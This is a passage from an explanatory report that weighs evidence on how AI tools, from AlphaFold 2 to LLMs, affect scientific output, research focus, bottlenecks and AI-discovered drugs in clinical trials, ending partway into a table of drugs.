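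The comparison has to use percentages because the groups differ so much in size. The number of papers about solved proteins fell by 200, and the number about unsolved proteins fell by 4. Subtracting these would give unsolved proteins a gain of 196 papers, more than they had in total. The method also assumes that, without AlphaFold 2, the number of papers about each group would have changed by the same percentage. Nobody can observe that, but the two groups followed similar trends from 2017 to 2020.

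### More research on unsolved proteins

Basic research on unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that covered more than one protein. By 2024 the difference was 35–40%. The rise appeared in papers about what proteins do, when cells make them, how they interact and how they relate to disease. Only papers on phenotypes, the visible traits that a protein affects, showed no clear change.

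In the version that splits each paper among the proteins it covers, papers fell by 39% for solved proteins and by 26% for unsolved ones. Relative to solved proteins, unsolved ones therefore gained about 22% (0.74/0.61). The falls are probably due at least partly to the time experts need to add new papers to Swiss-Prot. If they add papers about little-known proteins first, this delay would make unsolved proteins appear to gain in recent years even without AlphaFold 2. The largest estimates are for 2024, the year whose records are probably least complete.

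Evidence from a different source makes this explanation less likely. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used software to find gene names in titles and abstracts, so their data don't depend on the experts' backlog. Among 248,191 papers that use structural information, the share about genes without an experimental structure had been falling before 2021. By 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the earlier trend, a relative gain of about 22%. The result was similar when they used papers that don't rely on protein structures as a comparison group. Research on previously neglected human genes also gained.

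A relative gain in papers on unsolved proteins doesn't necessarily mean more research overall. From 2017 to 2020, Hill and Stein's two groups were roughly similar in size, with about 110,000 papers on solved proteins and 85,000 on unsolved ones. Suppose for simplicity that each group would have had 100 papers, but biologists switched 10 of them from solved to unsolved proteins. The groups would then have 90 and 110 papers, and 110/90 is a relative rise of 22% with no extra papers. The result is therefore good evidence that AlphaFold 2 changed what biologists study, but weak evidence that they produce more research.

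It is also unclear how much of the shift came directly from the predictions. Papers about unsolved proteins cite AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers about solved ones, which suggests AlphaFold is a cause. But only about 2% of all the papers cite it, far too few to produce a 35–40% shift by themselves. Either many biologists use the predictions without citing them, as Hill and Stein suspect, or something else contributed.

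### No clear change in early drug research

A predicted structure could also help chemists find drugs, so Hill and Stein counted entries in ChEMBL, a database of published tests of how molecules act on proteins. They found no significant shift towards unsolved proteins.

Early drug research could still have shifted as much as basic research did without this study detecting it. The study's estimate is a rise of 2%, with a 95% range from a fall of 22% to a rise of 34%. Drug companies also keep many of their tests secret, so much of their work may be missing from ChEMBL.

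If drug research hasn't shifted, a likely reason is that chemists need to know more than a protein's shape. Before chemists spend money on testing molecules, biologists have to show that the protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. Proteins with unsolved structures averaged 0.17 papers each in the four years before AlphaFold 2, compared with 2.5 for those with solved structures, so this work had barely started for most of the unsolved ones. A shortage of possible targets is a less convincing reason, because drugs might be able to act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and approved drugs target only about 15% of these.

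### Why other studies reach different results

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) matched researchers on their publication history, discipline, location and work on Covid-19, and found that structural biologists who built on AlphaFold 2 deposited 45–49% more structures than the field's baseline. Their structures also more often differed from known ones. However, these biologists published only 2.5% more papers.

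This result and the steady total that Hill and Stein found can both be true. Sun and colleagues found that about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 belong to papers that cite AlphaFold. Suppose that 20 of every 100 structures come from AlphaFold users, and that AlphaFold 2 raised their output by 47%. Without it, they would have made 20/1.47, or about 14, and the total would have been about 94 instead of 100. A rise of about 7% is hard to see in counts that go up and down every quarter.

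The 47% may also be too high, because researchers chose whether to use AlphaFold 2. The Innovation Growth Lab study acknowledges that those who did may be more innovative or better funded than other biologists. Users of other new methods showed smaller gains, so a general interest in new tools probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The studies differ most on whether AlphaFold 2 leads experimenters to study unfamiliar proteins. Sun and colleagues call a structure novel if the archive held no earlier structure of a protein sharing at least about 70% of its amino acids. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after 2021. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend, almost entirely because the expected decline didn't happen. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins with confident predictions.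 But biologists who study unfamiliar proteins have the most use for a prediction, so they would cite AlphaFold more often even if it hadn't influenced their choice of protein.

Mohnen and Gans reach a less hopeful conclusion. They measured each protein's coverage, the share of it that AlphaFold 2 predicts with a confidence of at least 70, and compared proteins with high and low coverage from 2017 to 2025. Full coverage raised the number of deposited structures by 41%, and the number of further structures of already solved proteins by 64%. The number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. The newly solved proteins were more often close relatives of known ones, and completely new folds became rarer. Since developers train later models on the same archive of deposited structures, they worry that these models will learn little about unfamiliar kinds of protein.

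Different definitions of novelty may explain part of the conflict. Sun and colleagues count a protein as novel even if it shares 60% of its amino acids with a solved one. Mohnen and Gans would place the same protein close to existing knowledge, because proteins that share more than 30% nearly always fold in the same way. They also used different samples. Sun and colleagues used the whole archive, while Mohnen and Gans used only proteins that were in Swiss-Prot before 2017. Applying both definitions to the same set of structures would show how much disagreement remains.

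Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026), as Hill and Stein describe it, found that biologists moved away from proteins with average confidence scores above 90, especially where few other researchers needed the structure. Hill and Stein found almost no such shift, but they averaged over all proteins, while Qian compared proteins within narrow classes. Suppose biologists divide their work equally between two classes with average scores of 92 and 80, which gives 86 overall. If they then choose proteins that score 2 points lower in each class, but do two-thirds of their work in the higher-scoring class, the overall average is still 86.

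Qian's result can also fit with the 41% rise, because a rough prediction may make an experiment easier while a nearly perfect one makes it less necessary. A protein that scores 75 throughout has full coverage by Mohnen and Gans's measure but is far below Qian's cut-off.

### Why do biologists still run the experiments?

The evidence best supports the view that predictions and experiments complement each other. Biologists increasingly use predictions as starting structures, and Mohnen and Gans found the clearest growth in structures that show a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule, which AlphaFold 2 cannot show. This work grew most on the proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well, and there would be little reason to expect that if biologists were simply carrying on as before.

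Habit may still be part of why structural biologists run experiments. Hill and Stein note that many have permanent jobs and may prefer the work they trained for, even when it adds little to a prediction. In the survey that the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project quotes, 29% of structural biologists said they never trust predictions enough to skip an experiment, and 42% said they usually don't. Only 6% trust them always or most of the time. Their caution is reasonable given the errors in high-confidence predictions, but they also have an interest in believing that their skills are still needed. Publication in leading journals suggests that the experiments are valuable, although the reviewers may have the same training.

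Researchers could test this by comparing each new structure with the prediction available beforehand and recording how often the difference changed a biological conclusion. If it rarely did, many of the experiments were probably unnecessary. They could also compare established laboratories with new ones. If scientists keep running the experiments out of habit, people who entered the field after 2021 should run fewer of them than newcomers used to.

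It may also be too early to see experiments decline. Newer models that predict how proteins bind drugs and other molecules could replace some of the experiments that were still needed after AlphaFold 2. If so, deposits of experimental structures should fall first for the kinds of structure these models predict well, while experiments on moving or unusual proteins continue.

Drugs take longer to arrive. Biologists published the first structures of a key HIV protein in 1989, and regulators approved the first drug against it in 1995, after speeding up a process that usually takes 10 to 15 years. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill argues that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up. The ChEMBL data are too imprecise to confirm this. A better test would follow the unsolved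 proteins that biologists have since linked to a disease. If chemists start testing molecules on those proteins but not on the rest, they were held back by not knowing the proteins' role in disease. If they don't, the obstacle is something else, such as the cost of developing a drug for an unproven target.

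## Do scientists who use AI get more research done?

Economists could follow the effects of AlphaFold 2 because biologists deposit protein structures in a public archive. No archive records how scientists in general use AI or what they achieve with it, so researchers have instead measured the hours scientists think they save, the papers they write, and the citations those papers receive. All of these can rise without any gain in reliable knowledge, which is much harder to measure.

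### Hours saved

The broadest study is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT research group FutureTech. It combines about 15 million interactions with Google's LLM Gemini, a list of some 2,690 specialised models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and the UK.

In the Gemini records, scientists used the LLM more than their share of employment would suggest, mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. Software identified their conversations by removing those unrelated to work or from education, keeping those from occupations in which research is common, and then selecting the scientific ones. Scientists used specialised models for different tasks, such as predicting, classifying and generating data. In the survey, these models were about as popular as coding assistants, so a study of chatbots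 alone would miss much of how scientists use AI.

The estimate of time saved comes only from the survey, because usage records can't show whether the work went faster. Scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, the same work now takes 38 hours, so a full week would produce about 18% more (45/38).

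Scientists spend some of the time they save with AI checking its output. Codreanu tells Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the 7 hours don't already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking keeps 5.25 hours, and the gain falls from 18% to 13%. Codreanu tells Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that scientists in health and the life sciences spend the largest share of their saved time on validation, because they often have to test an AI prediction in a laboratory.

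Google's researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may attract people who use AI a lot. Fifteen of the 18 authors have positions at Google or Google DeepMind. Google benefits if scientists believe that AI saves them time, but it has less reason to exaggerate the time they spend checking.

OpenAI's own study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), produced higher numbers. It analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists followed up on the AI's answer after about a third of their requests. The study also included a survey of 251 of the scientists. The journalist Xu Yue (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that those surveyed thought AI let them complete research tasks almost twice as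 fast, and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. About 45% said that the time they spend checking or correcting answers limits the value of AI.

A scientist who uses AI to cut some of their work from 14 hours a week to 7 would report both a doubling of speed and a saving of 7 hours a week. Speed-ups on individual tasks therefore sound more impressive than their effect on the whole week.

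The scientists in OpenAI's study had all signed up for the plan, so they probably get more out of AI than most. The study's three authors all work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. A more serious problem with all the surveys is that respondents must compare their week with an imagined one without AI. In METR's first trial, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. About half of OpenAI's respondents predicted that AI will bring some discoveries forward by three to six years, which is even less certain.

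### Ideas waiting for a test

In Google's survey, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

A laboratory can get more done even as its backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with 10 hypotheses a month and test all of them. With AI, it comes up with 20 and tests 12. Its backlog grows by 8 a month, but it tests 20% more than before. Whether it also learns more depends on which 12 it picks, and Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses. A single survey also can't show how many scientists would have reported a growing backlog without AI.

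One concern is that AI may lead scientists to pick safer ideas. About half of respondents said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most said that it had led to broader and more ambitious research agendas.

### More manuscripts

Counts of papers don't depend on anyone's guess about the past. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. They were posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on the archives arXiv (fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (the social sciences, law and the humanities).

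Kusumegi and colleagues identified LLM users by the words in their abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. Finding one word that is, say, five times as common in the rewritten abstracts is weak evidence of an LLM, but the many words in an abstract can together provide strong evidence. The researchers counted an author as an LLM user from the first paper whose abstract scored above a threshold. They then compared how the output of these authors changed after that date with the output of similar authors who had no such paper. They left out the core fields of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway.

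Authors who started using LLMs increased their output relative to those who hadn't by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gain was largest for those who probably find English hardest to write. It ranged from 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the time saved was in writing.

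The percentages may be too high because of how the researchers dated the first use of an LLM. The detector can identify a user only when that person posts a paper. Suppose an author posts 2 papers in a quiet year and 6 in a busy one, and each paper has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold. The chance that at least one paper does is 36% in the quiet year (1 − 0.8²) and 74% in the busy year (1 − 0.8⁶). The recorded start of LLM use will therefore tend to fall in a busy period, and some of the extra papers will look like an effect of the LLM even if it made no difference. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also note that scientists who choose to use an LLM may have been about to write more anyway.

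Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Those who used agents posted more working papers. However, researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents, and they may have more time, money and help with their research.

### Three times as many papers?

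The largest difference in output comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to judge from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. Measured against expert judgments, it had an F1 score of 0.875. BERT classified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75%, as using AI.

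This approach identifies people who used AI as a research method, a different group from the one Kusumegi and colleagues studied. Most of the period predates chatbots. The most common AI methods include neural networks that analyse images and principal component analysis, which many scientists would call statistics. A biologist who only used an LLM to polish the text would normally not count as an AI user.

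Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first research project 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't.

A large gap can appear even if AI has no effect, because a scientist with more papers has more chances to publish one that involves AI. Suppose half of all scientists write 10 papers in their career and half write 100, and each paper has a 0.75% chance of involving AI. The chance of having at least one AI paper is then 7% for the first half and 53% for the second (1 − 0.9925¹⁰ and 1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰). Scientists with an AI paper will have written 89 papers on average, 2.2 times the average of 40 for those without one.

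To make the comparison fairer, Hao and colleagues looked separately at scientists who had published continuously for years and at scientists who had been in similar positions early in their careers. The AI users still came out ahead, and the researchers conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage. But two scientists who start out alike may later differ in funding, ambition or team size, all of which can raise output and make it easier to use AI. The researchers concede that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

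An early version of the study gives another reason for caution. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, used a larger set of papers and counted a larger share of them as AI research. Some of the results changed a lot between the versions:

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| Share counted as AI research | 1.57% | 0.75% |
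| Papers per year, AI users relative to others | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
| Citations per year, AI users relative to others | 3.16 times | 4.84 times |
| Earlier start as a project leader | About 4 years | 1.37 years |
| Spread of topics in AI papers | 5.0% smaller | 4.6% smaller |
| Engagement between later papers | 24% lower | 22% lower |

The apparent advantages of scientists who use AI depend heavily on which papers the researchers include and what they count as AI. The figure of 3.02 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a scientist started using AI. The results on topics and engagement vary much less with these choices.

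### A randomised experiment with 31,000 papers

Randomly choosing who gets help from AI removes the selection problem. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, using papers posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. An LLM system wrote comments on each paper, suggested alternative titles and checked the grammar. The team then emailed a link to this feedback to the researchers behind a randomly chosen half of the papers, and sent no email about the other half. The analysis covers the 31,020 papers that still had only one version on arXiv when the emails went out.

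Over the next month, the papers with feedback had 12.55% more revisions than the others. The emails led to one extra revision for every 200 papers, or roughly 78 across the 15,542 papers in the treatment group. The number is small because authors rarely revised within a month. Based on these figures, there were about four revisions per 100 papers without feedback.

The effect was clearer for people who may have less access to comments from colleagues. It was about 20% for papers from outside English-speaking countries and for authors with less-cited work, and 19% for authors early in their careers. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect for authors in English-speaking countries or for established scientists.

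Since the other authors received no email, the message may have worked partly as a reminder that the paper existed. The revisions tended to change content and not just grammar, which suggests that some authors used the comments, but this part of the analysis was exploratory. The estimate also includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger.

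The experiment is good evidence that AI feedback, or at least an email offering it, makes some authors revise their papers. It doesn't show whether the revised papers were better. Wang and colleagues also estimated how much of the text in the authors' abstracts over the following year was written by LLMs. Among authors who had hardly used LLMs before, the average was 15.0% for those who had received feedback and 14.2% for the others.

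### Longer papers and more assistants

A scientist can also use saved time to make one paper more thorough instead of writing a second, which would not show up in a count of papers. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, looked at economics, where authors often thank their research assistants by name. Assistants clean data, write code and search the literature, all of which LLMs can now do, so one might expect economists who use AI to need fewer assistants.

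Fourie collected 56,585 records from 24 series of working papers and found the opposite pattern. The main analysis compares each economist's papers since 2023 that disclose AI use with those that don't. Papers disclosing AI use named 0.55 more assistants than the others, which averaged 0.83. The papers disclosing AI use were also about five pages (10%) longer, with roughly 70% of the extra length in the appendices. The extra assistants appeared only in papers where AI had helped with work such as coding or data. Papers where it had helped only with the writing showed no clear difference.

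Fourie explains this with a simple model:

assistant hours = hours per analysis × number of analyses

AI can save research assistants time on each analysis and still create more work for them overall. Suppose an economist's study has 10 analyses, and AI cuts the time an assistant spends on each from 10 hours to 6. The study now takes 60 hours instead of 100. But because each analysis takes less time, the economist may decide to run 20 of them, which takes 120 hours.

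The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Comparing papers by the same economist removes lasting differences between people, but not differences between projects. An economist with an unusually large project has more reason both to hire assistants and to use AI. Some authors may also report help more thoroughly on certain papers, but this is less convincing because papers that used AI only for writing would then have more named assistants too.

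The numbers are also fragile. Only 468 of the 7,243 papers in the comparison disclosed the use of AI, and most of the useful variation comes from a handful of series. When Fourie left out papers that thanked more than eight assistants, the difference shrank by about two-fifths. Thanking more assistants doesn't necessarily mean they worked more hours in total, because one assistant may do a small job on each of three papers. Longer appendices may contain useful checks or just more tables.

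The study also reveals a weakness in research that infers AI use from writing style. A detector flagged the prose as AI-like in only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use. An economist who uses an agent to clean data but writes the paper alone leaves no trace of AI in the prose. Kusumegi and colleagues probably counted many such people as non-users, which would make the difference between users and non-users look smaller than it is. Busy years make it look larger, and nobody knows which error is greater.

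### Citations and the range of topics

Citations show how much attention a paper gets from other researchers. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers. Some of these papers are probably more useful, but others may be cited more because their methods are fashionable or because a growing number of AI researchers need earlier work to cite. The citations are also concentrated, with 22% of AI papers receiving 80% of them.

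To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured how far each batch extends from its centre:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, c is the average position of all papers in the batch, and the maximum comes from the paper farthest from c. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. AI papers were also closer together on a second measure, which depends on how evenly the papers spread over the space.

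The study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI, so this result doesn't show that AI has narrowed science, though people often read it that way. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and the rest could cover as much ground as ever. Papers that share a method also tend to share vocabulary, which probably brings them closer together even when their subjects differ.

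Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI most on topics with plenty of data, and that a topic's popularity and funding made little difference. This is a concern because, if AI makes it easier to publish on those topics, ambitious scientists may move to them and leave questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomena began, to others.

The 22% drop in engagement is a drop in how often papers that build on the same earlier study cite each other. Among ten such papers, for example, if 9 of the 45 possible pairs would normally be linked by a citation, a 22% drop leaves about 7. Hao and colleagues conclude that research that uses AI tends to gather around popular problems, where many groups work in parallel and take little notice of each other. Some groups may repeat each other's work.

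LLMs may have a different effect from the older methods that dominate these data. A neural network needs a large dataset, whereas a chatbot can point a scientist to an obscure paper that an ordinary search would miss. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who started using LLMs cited more books, and work that was slightly less well-known and slightly newer, by about 0.4 years for a typical reference. But these changes are small, and a scientist who cites more obscure papers may still be studying the same popular question.

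### Does the extra work hold up?

Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among papers with such signs, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

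Editors used to be able to judge a little of the care behind a paper from its polished, complicated prose, but they can no longer do so with LLM-assisted papers. The reversal doesn't show that LLM-assisted papers are worse on average. Publication is also an imperfect measure, because the researchers followed papers from 2023 onwards only until June 2024, and many journals take longer than that to accept a paper.

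References to papers that don't exist are a more direct sign of careless work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023 there was one made-up reference for every 2,828 papers, but by early 2026 the rate was about ten times as high, at one for every 277. A paper with a fabricated reference may still have correct results, but apparently none of its authors looked up the source.

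Castellacci and colleagues also point out that the number of papers per researcher has risen, while measures of novelty and breakthroughs have not risen similarly. However, the studies they cite for novelty and breakthroughs appeared between 2011 and 2023, too early to show whether LLMs have increased either.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI, as it explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

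Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 papers posted in a month used to contain something worth building on, and 2,400 of 40,000 do now. A study that counts preprints would report a gain of 100%, but the number of useful papers has risen by only 20%. Readers now have to look through about 17 papers to find a useful one, up from 10. The study would also report a gain if researchers simply divided one result among three papers. The true proportions are unknown, and some of the additional papers on arXiv are surely good.

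### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, there seemed to be much better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a late 2024 preprint by an MIT doctoral student in economics, claimed that a large US company gave an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists in its research laboratory, one group of teams at a time in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation supposedly rose by 17%.

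Economists and journalists cited the results widely until people began to question whether the data were real. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. arXiv withdrew the preprint at MIT's request.

None of the preprint's numbers can count as evidence any more. That includes its most quoted claim, that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the weakest third gained little, supposedly because the best were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to test. The claim may still be true, but other evidence would have to support it.

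The preprint had appeared to combine a random rollout with data on new materials, patents and products, which are closer to discovery than paper counts. The experiment on AI feedback was randomized but measured revisions and later use of LLMs, not discoveries. Hao and colleagues measured whole careers but could not control who used AI. To provide the evidence the preprint seemed to offer, a company or funder would have to introduce an AI tool in random order and let outsiders inspect the data. Independent laboratories would also have to confirm that the new materials exist and work, since a tool can easily increase the number of materials scientists report.

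## Why do faster steps not always mean faster discoveries?

Even when AI speeds up most of a researcher's tasks, the project as a whole can speed up much less because its other steps take as long as before. The time saved on a single project is easy to calculate, but economists and AI developers disagree about how long the slow steps will stay slow across a whole field.

### A 24-month project

Suppose a project takes 24 months, 12 for collecting data and 12 for all other work, such as reading, planning, coding and writing. If AI makes the other work ten times as fast, that work takes 1.2 months and the whole project takes 13.2, so the project is about 1.8 times as fast (24/13.2). Even if the other work took no time, the project would be only twice as fast, because collecting data would still take 12 months.

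Suppose AI also chooses the experiments so well that the team needs only a sixth as many. Data collection falls to 2 months and the whole project to 3.2 months, making it 7.5 times as fast. Better experiments alone would have cut the project to 14 months, making it 1.7 times as fast. The two improvements do far more together because each shortens the work that would otherwise limit the gain from the other. A sixfold cut is optimistic because, although it matches the median acceleration factor for self-driving labs, most of those comparisons were with choosing experiments at random.

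Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. The biologist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies it to a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. The 5% is an illustration, and the share would be much larger in a project that consists mostly of coding. But Blekhman's list of other delays is long. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, recruiting patients can take years, and mice with the right genes take many months to breed.

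Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that wants to speed up drug discovery with AI. The company says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own animal facility, had its experiments approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

### One project or many at once

How long one project takes is different from how many a team can finish in a year. In the example, the team now works only 1.2 months on each project. If a separate facility collects the data, the team can start a new project every 1.2 months and finish ten a year instead of one, though each still takes 13.2 months from start to finish.

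The facility must then handle ten sets of experiments at once. If it has room for only two, the team will finish two projects a year, however fast it plans and writes.

Running projects side by side also doesn't help when each depends on the one before it. Five projects in a row used to take ten years and would now take five and a half. A company that wants many independent drug candidates cares mostly about projects per year, while a patient whose treatment depends on a series of discoveries cares about how long the whole series takes.

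### Jones's model of bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) extends this reasoning to whole fields. In his model, research consists of many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

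A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks so as to make as much progress as possible. Progress then grows at the rate

Ż/Z = ζ Z^(φ−1) D / [γ(µ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival with a certain cancer, and D is the budget. Machines do a share γ of the tasks. M is their average productivity and µ is their cost, so one unit of machine work costs µ/M. One unit of human work costs w/H. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder.

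The bottleneck parameter θ determines how the tasks combine. If θ were 1, progress would depend on the ordinary average, and excellent work on one task could make up for poor work on another. At θ = −1, it depends on the harmonic average, which the weakest tasks dominate. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones describes a team whose productivity is 1 at every task and then becomes infinite at half of them. The harmonic average rises only to 2. Likewise, half of the 24-month project became ten times as fast and half stayed the same, so the whole project became only 1.8 times as fast, which is the harmonic average of 10 and 1.

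With θ = −1 and about a third of research spending going to things other than labour, as US and OECD figures suggest, the formula sets these upper limits:

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Greatest gain in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of today's non-labour tasks | 1.44 times |
| All of today's non-labour tasks | 2.25 times |
| All of these and 25% of today's human tasks | 4 times |
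| All of these and 50% of today's human tasks | 9 times |
| All of these and 90% of today's human tasks | 225 times |

The figure of 2.25 can be understood as 1.5 × 1.5. Human tasks account for two-thirds of what limits progress, so removing every other limit makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it spent on machines to human work, which buys 1.5 times as much of it. If a field can't find the extra researchers, its progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

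The figure of 1.44 is closer to what would happen if AI became far better at the computing laboratories already do, because non-labour spending also covers buildings, chemicals and telescopes. Jones chose the share of one half as an example, so the exact number means little.

The lower rows show that it matters much more for AI to take on new tasks than to get better at the ones it already does. Progress would be about ten times as fast if AI took over 60% of the tasks humans now do and machines were 100 times as productive as they are today. If AI took over 80%, machines would only need to be ten times as productive. These figures assume that machines already do half of all research tasks.

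All of these are gains in progress per dollar at the time the better AI arrives. The model doesn't include the minimum time a task takes, so it implies that more money could speed up a five-year trial like any other task. The initial gain in growth may also fade, because if φ is below 1, each further percentage gain gets harder as the field advances. Jones says the evidence suggests that φ is below 1 for economic growth and for Moore's law.

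### Where does the bottleneck parameter come from?

The results depend heavily on θ. If AI does all of today's non-labour tasks infinitely well, the maximum gain is 1.8 times at θ = −2, 2.25 at −1, 3.4 at −0.5 and about 86 at −0.1. A modest error in θ could therefore make the estimated gain far too large or too small.

Jones takes the value of −1 from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They looked at how research teams' results vary with their members to measure how much weaker members hold back stronger ones. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields of science and technology. It was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median field.

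The study varied people, not machines or tasks. Jones notes this and argues that the same principles apply, but a weak colleague and a slow experiment may hold back a project in different ways. For example, a strong team member can redo a colleague's analysis but can't make up for a missing clinical trial. Researchers also differ far less from one another than a future AI might differ from a person, so the largest numbers in the table are well outside the range the study observed.

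Researchers may also change their methods when one task takes very little time or money. For example, if simulations become good enough, engineers will build fewer prototypes instead of waiting for them. Bottlenecks would then slow research less in the long run than a study of existing teams suggests. They may slow it more where the law requires a particular step.

Jones also offers a historical argument. A computer can run a regression with a million observations in seconds, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Yet economists don't seem to be learning about the economy ten times faster than before. This fits strong bottlenecks, but it would also fit weaker ones if calculation was only a small part of economists' work. Jones suggests testing this more directly by varying how well each task in a project is done and measuring the effect on the result.

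### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

AI is good at designing drug molecules, but the drugs must still go through trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or another treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. About 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3, according to figures from the FDA, the US drug regulator, in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

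*Redefining drug discovery* cites a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88%) had succeeded in Phase 1 trials by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. In Phase 2, where the sample was even smaller, about 40% succeeded, which is close to the usual rate.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 trials mostly test the molecule's properties, such as its safety and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 trials test the biological idea that acting on a certain protein will help patients. AI seems to have improved the molecules without yet making the biological ideas more reliable.

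Even the Phase 1 advantage is uncertain. If the normal success rate is 70%, as in the FDA's figures, a group of 24 ordinary drugs would do at least as well as the AI drugs about 4% of the time. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many of the results come from the companies themselves.

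Of 100 ordinary drugs that enter trials, about 70 pass Phase 1, 23 pass Phase 2 and 6 pass Phase 3. If the advantage is real, so that 88 pass Phase 1, and the later rates stay the same, about 8 pass Phase 3. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate instead would let about 13 pass Phase 3.

As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The tracker lists three that have gone furthest:

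| Drug | Disease | Stage | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
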